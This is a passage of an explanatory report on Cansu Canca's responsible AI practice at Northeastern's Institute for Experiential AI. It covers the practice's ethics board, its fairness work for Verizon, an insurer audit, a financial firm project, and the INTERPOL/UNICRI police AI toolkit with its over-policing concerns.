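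No cases or outcomes from the board's work have been published either. In May 2026 the Institute for Experiential AI's *Case Studies* listed nine case studies and 33 shorter business cases, and credited none of them to the board. In the closest one, the Institute helped a financial firm design its own external ethics board. Clients may have insisted on confidentiality, or the board may have had very few clients.

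The board's founders promised more than ordinary consulting, so the board has less reason than an ordinary consultant to keep quiet about its clients. Canca wanted it to contribute "to the progress of the practice". TechTarget reported the board's hope that governments would base laws on some of its work, but legislators can't learn from unpublished cases. Momin Malik, a board member from the Mayo Clinic, said the board was filling a place where government had perhaps fallen short, been too slow or "outright failed".

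Sandler and Basl wrote in 2019 that no AI ethics committee yet had an established record of effectiveness. They recommended regular checks on the committees, in which outsiders could observe meetings, evaluate past decisions or submit test cases. A board of 44 people could go further and give the same test case to two separate teams. If one team told the clinics to drop double-booking and the other approved it, future clients would learn that the advice depends heavily on who gets the case. The Institute could also publish how many requests the board has received, how many the chairs declined and how often clients followed the advice, without naming any clients.

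## What has the practice done with companies, public bodies and faculty?

The board has published no cases, but the Institute has described some of its other work on responsible AI, usually in a sentence or a paragraph. The work for Verizon, the US phone company, has the most outside evidence behind it.

### Verizon

Verizon asked the Institute for help with using AI responsibly. They worked on a responsible AI roadmap, a framework for assessing AI risks, and metrics for evaluating models, according to the Institute's *Resources* page. The Institute's *Verizon Communications* case study credits "our Responsible AI leaders" but does not name them in its public summary.

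Ricardo Baeza-Yates said at a summit on Northeastern's Oakland campus that the Institute had created a method for monitoring fairness as part of Verizon's risk framework, according to Northeastern Global News.

A model can pass a fairness test at launch and become unfair later, so a company may want to keep monitoring it. Verizon has models that predict which of its more than 100 million customers are likely to leave, according to VentureBeat. Suppose, hypothetically, that it used one to decide who gets a discount for staying. At launch, the model identifies 70 of every 100 customers who are about to leave, among both younger and older customers. A year later, a rival starts targeting older customers, who now leave for reasons that weren't in the model's training data. The model then identifies only 50 of every 100 older customers who are about to leave, so more of them miss out on discounts.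 A monthly check would catch this drop even though nobody has changed the software.

Wael Mahmoud, a machine learning lead at Airbnb, made the same point at the summit. He said that populations shift, so a fairness constraint that works now may not work in a few years.

Baeza-Yates added that the method's impact depends on the people who use it and whether they get the support they need. A chart showing that the model is failing older customers is useful only if someone at Verizon has the job of reading it and the authority to take the model out of use.

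Verizon published its roadmap as a white paper with Northeastern in the first half of 2024. In VentureBeat's article, Michael Raj, a Verizon vice president, said the company was expanding its responsible AI unit and tracking bias as its models drift. Data scientists also had to register their models with a central team for security review.

Verizon published its own description, *Responsible AI Program* (2024), that September. It describes a central program with a dedicated team and support from the company's privacy and human rights staff. The program's five principles cover governance, privacy, human rights, technical robustness and transparency. A Verizon executive later told CDO Magazine that every model goes through peer review, legal evaluation and ethical oversight before it goes into production, and that employees must complete a training course before using AI tools.

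Verizon has a responsible AI program, and parts of it resemble what the Institute says it delivered. It is less clear how much of the program came from Northeastern. Verizon's description doesn't mention the university, though companies often leave their consultants out of such documents. Neither side has published how many models Verizon has changed or dropped because of the program, which would be the most informative figure about it.

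Canca's part is also unclear. She directed the practice and shared a panel with Baeza-Yates and Verizon's Xuning (Mike) Tang in October 2023, according to Northeastern University's (2023) conference program. She was probably involved, but Baeza-Yates is the one who has described the work in public.

### An audit of an insurer's model

The Institute for Experiential AI audited an insurer's AI system for bias. The system predicts how claims will resolve for long-term disability insurance, which pays people part of their income when illness or injury keeps them from working for months or years. The Institute's *Resources* page doesn't name the insurer or the auditors. The practice sells this kind of audit, so its staff may well have done the work, but there is no evidence that Canca was personally involved.

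The auditors interviewed stakeholders, analyzed the data, and tested whether the system was fair to groups and to individuals. They looked at demographic and socioeconomic factors.

A model can be fair to groups and still be unfair to individuals by treating similar people differently. Suppose a model predicts who will be back at work within a year, and it is right 80% of the time for both men and women. It could still give a nurse from a poor neighborhood a much worse outlook than a nurse from a rich one, even if both are the same age and have the same back injury and treatment. Comparing the results for men and women would not reveal this.

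The prediction might still be accurate, perhaps because the poorer nurse lives an hour from the nearest physical therapist and will recover more slowly. Whether she is wronged then depends on what the insurer does with the prediction. It could help her by sending a case manager to arrange transport, or take advantage of her by pressing her to accept a small settlement. An audit therefore has to cover how the company uses the model as well as the model itself.

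The interviews can also reveal problems in the data. A claim can close because the person recovered or because they gave up on the paperwork. If the insurer's records don't distinguish the two, a model trained on them may learn that people who give up easily recover quickly. A statistician could miss this, but a claims handler would probably mention it.

The Institute says the auditors recommended ways to reduce bias, monitor the model and govern the insurer's AI and data. It doesn't say, possibly for reasons of confidentiality, whether they found any bias or whether the insurer followed the advice. The public can therefore learn what kind of audit the Institute offers, but almost nothing about how this model treated people.

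For one recruiting platform, the Institute also built an engine that grades transcripts of technical interviews. It says the engine improves fairness in hiring but gives no test results. An outside audit, using the methods the Institute used on the insurer, would be more convincing than the Institute's own claim.

### Six months with a financial firm

In a broader project, the Institute advised executives at an unnamed financial services firm for six months on assessing ethical risks, governing data, reducing bias and explaining what their models do. Explanations matter in finance, where US lenders, for example, generally have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The site again credits the Institute and names no staff.

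The project also supported the design of a framework for an external ethics advisory board. The Institute doesn't say whether the firm appointed a board.

As with the Institute's own board, much would depend on who could bring it a case. If only executives could, the board would see only the problems they were willing to show it. A loan officer who thought the credit model was rejecting good customers would need another way to reach the board. Six months is long enough to write such rules, but probably too short to learn whether executives would listen when the board disagreed with them.

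### A toolkit for the police

Canca has also worked on the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement, a guide to AI for police forces. INTERPOL, the international police organization, and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, produced it with some funding from the European Union. UNICRI (2023) announced the launch in Singapore on June 8, 2023. The 2024 revision added examples, case studies and fuller advice on AI strategy, according to INTERPOL's *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (2024).

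According to AI Ethics Lab, Canca worked on the toolkit as a consultant, so this work is more clearly hers than the practice's.

Northeastern Global News' *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically* says INTERPOL and UNICRI's toolkit is "based largely on the work of Cansu Canca". The toolkit partly supports this. Its *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) cites her 2020 article and adopts her distinction between core and instrumental principles, along with her rule for swapping instrumental ones.

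But the police version has five core principles (lawfulness, minimization of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance), where Canca had three. Lawfulness underpins the rest, which makes sense for organizations that can search homes and detain people. UNICRI also credits a group of experts who met regularly from November 2020, and consultations with police, industry, prosecutors and human rights specialists. Canca clearly shaped the framework, but "largely" may overstate her role in a toolkit of seven documents.

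Those documents include an introduction, the principles, a roadmap for organizing an agency and a technical reference book. Agencies fill in the other three: a readiness questionnaire, a risk questionnaire and a workbook for each AI project. According to INTERPOL's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* page, the main users are police staff at any level, from local to national. INTERPOL hopes that developers, courts, lawyers and the public will use the toolkit too.

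The *Principles* document illustrates this with investigators of child sexual abuse who want software that scans confiscated devices and flags conversations that may contain evidence. The software will also read messages from people who are not suspects, including victims, so the agency must first find a law that clearly allows this, and shouldn't buy the software if there isn't one. The agency can legitimately use it to catch abusers faster, but not to try out the software in the field. Officers should stop scanning once the investigation closes, and the agency should choose a different product if it protects privacy better.

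### "Do you need AI?"

Canca told Northeastern Global News that she and her colleagues first ask a police agency whether it needs AI at all, because any new tool adds a risk. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024) places this question in the planning stage, before the agency builds or buys anything. The project team compares how the agency performs now with how it wants to perform, and asks whether it could close the gap without AI. Suppose officers spend too long writing reports, and the department wants software to write them. The team might find that half the questions on the form are unnecessary and could be cut instead.

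After the team has gone through the principles, colleagues who didn't answer the questions should, if possible, judge whether the project satisfies each principle. A manager then marks "Proceed" or "Do not proceed", or lists principles that need more work. Under the workbook, agencies should also end a project if the system turns out not to work, even if they have already spent money on it.

This procedure is sensible but starts awkwardly. The team considers whether it needs AI only after a cover sheet with fields for the AI project's name, start date and manager. People who run an AI project will seldom conclude that they don't need one, so it would be better to ask before anyone is appointed to run it. INTERPOL isn't neutral either, since it says that it "embraces and encourages" the use of AI in police work.

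### Over-policing

Perhaps the most serious objection to police AI is that it learns from records of where the police have been, which are a poor guide to where crime happens. Canca raises this herself, saying that some districts have a long history of over-policing and that "if you just look at that data, you're likely to overpolice those areas again".

Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 offenses a month. The police send 20 patrols to one and 10 to the other, and each patrol catches two offenses. The records now show 40 offenses in one neighborhood and 20 in the other. If software assigns next month's patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it will send 20 and 10 again. The records will keep matching the software's forecast, even though both neighborhoods have the same amount of crime.

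The toolkit's *Principles* document acknowledges that racial bias often leads to heavier policing of some communities, and that data can reveal race even when no one has recorded it. The workbook includes questions about where unfair bias might arise, whether the training data represent the population, and how people can challenge the system's decisions. Canca suggests supplementing the data. She also wants people to decide whether a neighborhood the software flags needs more patrols, or social workers and mental health professionals.

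Her last suggestion is the best of these, because the same forecast does much less harm if it leads to help instead of arrests. Its weakness is that a police chief usually commands patrols rather than social workers.

Better data would help too, but a team can't tell from police records alone which crimes are missing. It needs another source, such as a survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime. In the example, a good survey would show about the same amount of crime in both neighborhoods. A careful team might think of this when it reaches the question about representative data, but a team can also answer "yes" without checking.

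INTERPOL's page on the toolkit also lists "automatic patrol systems" among the successful uses of AI. If these include software used to decide where patrols go, INTERPOL is praising the use that critics have most reason to worry about.

The larger problem is that the toolkit is voluntary. UNICRI says that national authorities "retain full autonomy", so an agency can skip the workbook or ignore its own answers. People who think police should not use crime forecasts at all will want a law against them, which a toolkit cannot replace.

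Northeastern Global News reported that thousands of police officers had trained with the toolkit, and that Canca had led a session for 60 US police chiefs. In a follow-up project, INTERPOL and UNICRI are training the leaders of five police agencies and helping agencies assess whether they are ready for AI. The "results" listed on the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-POL* page are what the project is meant to achieve. The most useful result to publish would be the number of agencies that filled in the workbook and decided against an AI system. If no agency did, the question "do you need AI?" has little effect.

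### Work with faculty

According to Northeastern University, Canca is affiliated with its Ethics Institute and a data initiative at its business school, as well as the philosophy department. John Basl told the Institute for Experiential AI that the practice's clients get people who understand industry and also draw on "significant, meaningful ethics research". Basl is a colleague speaking on the Institute's own website, but combining industry knowledge with ethics research should help with jobs like the insurer's audit.

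Some of the Institute's faculty have gone further and made ethicists part of their teams. Eugene Tunik, who directed its work on AI and health, said in Northeastern Global News' *Why responsible AI is important to the future of business* that his group had an AI ethicist on every project, whether it was for research, a hospital or a company. He didn't say whether the ethicists came from the practice.

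Canca also does research with the practice's own scientists. In 2025 she and Annika Schoene published a study that found weaknesses in popular chatbots' safeguards for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

The practice's workshops bring in people from outside the university. In October 2023, Canca and Baeza-Yates led an invitation-only workshop on turning principles into practice, and the organizers invited more than 40 executives, academics and policymakers. In the smaller, more informal 2026 series, students, faculty, entrepreneurs and people from nonprofits meet in Boston to discuss a talk, usually with a commentator.

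At the February 19 session, the speaker described building responsible AI metrics and tools at Twitter and the US Census Bureau, according to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). The computer scientist Christo Wilson was the commentator. The format suits the subject because someone who has had to measure fairness at a large company can tell philosophers which of their distinctions remained useful in practice.

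### Teaching executives

Canca was the faculty lead for a two-day course in Boston for current and aspiring senior executives. Northeastern Global News' *Why it’s important for business executives to lead the way* quotes her arguing that leaders have to champion responsible AI themselves, because otherwise "it's just not going to stick". Baeza-Yates, Schoene and the ethicists Laura Haaber Ihle and Matthew Sample taught the course with her. Northeastern University (2025) also advertised a free certificate course on the ethics and governance of generative AI.

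At the executive course, Steve Johnson, who runs a company that uses AI for data entry in health care, told the executives not to believe in magic and to treat AI like any other software. He advised them to keep checking that it works, ask vendors how users can tell when it fails, and find out how it learns from people's corrections.

Johnson also warned that when a vendor promises 99% accuracy, the buyer should care about the other 1%. Canca's concern with fairness makes this warning more pressing, because the errors may fall mostly on one group. If a system handles 10,000 customers and gets 100 of them wrong, all 100 could be among 200 customers whose forms are in Spanish. The system would then be wrong about half of that group, and the vendor could still truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

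Andrew Grover, the chief risk officer of Bangor Savings Bank, called the course helpful and said Johnson's rules were easy to follow. The Institute also includes the bank in its case studies, so Grover was not fully independent. He said that when talking about AI, he kept quoting *Jurassic Park* on the difference between what people can do and what they should do.
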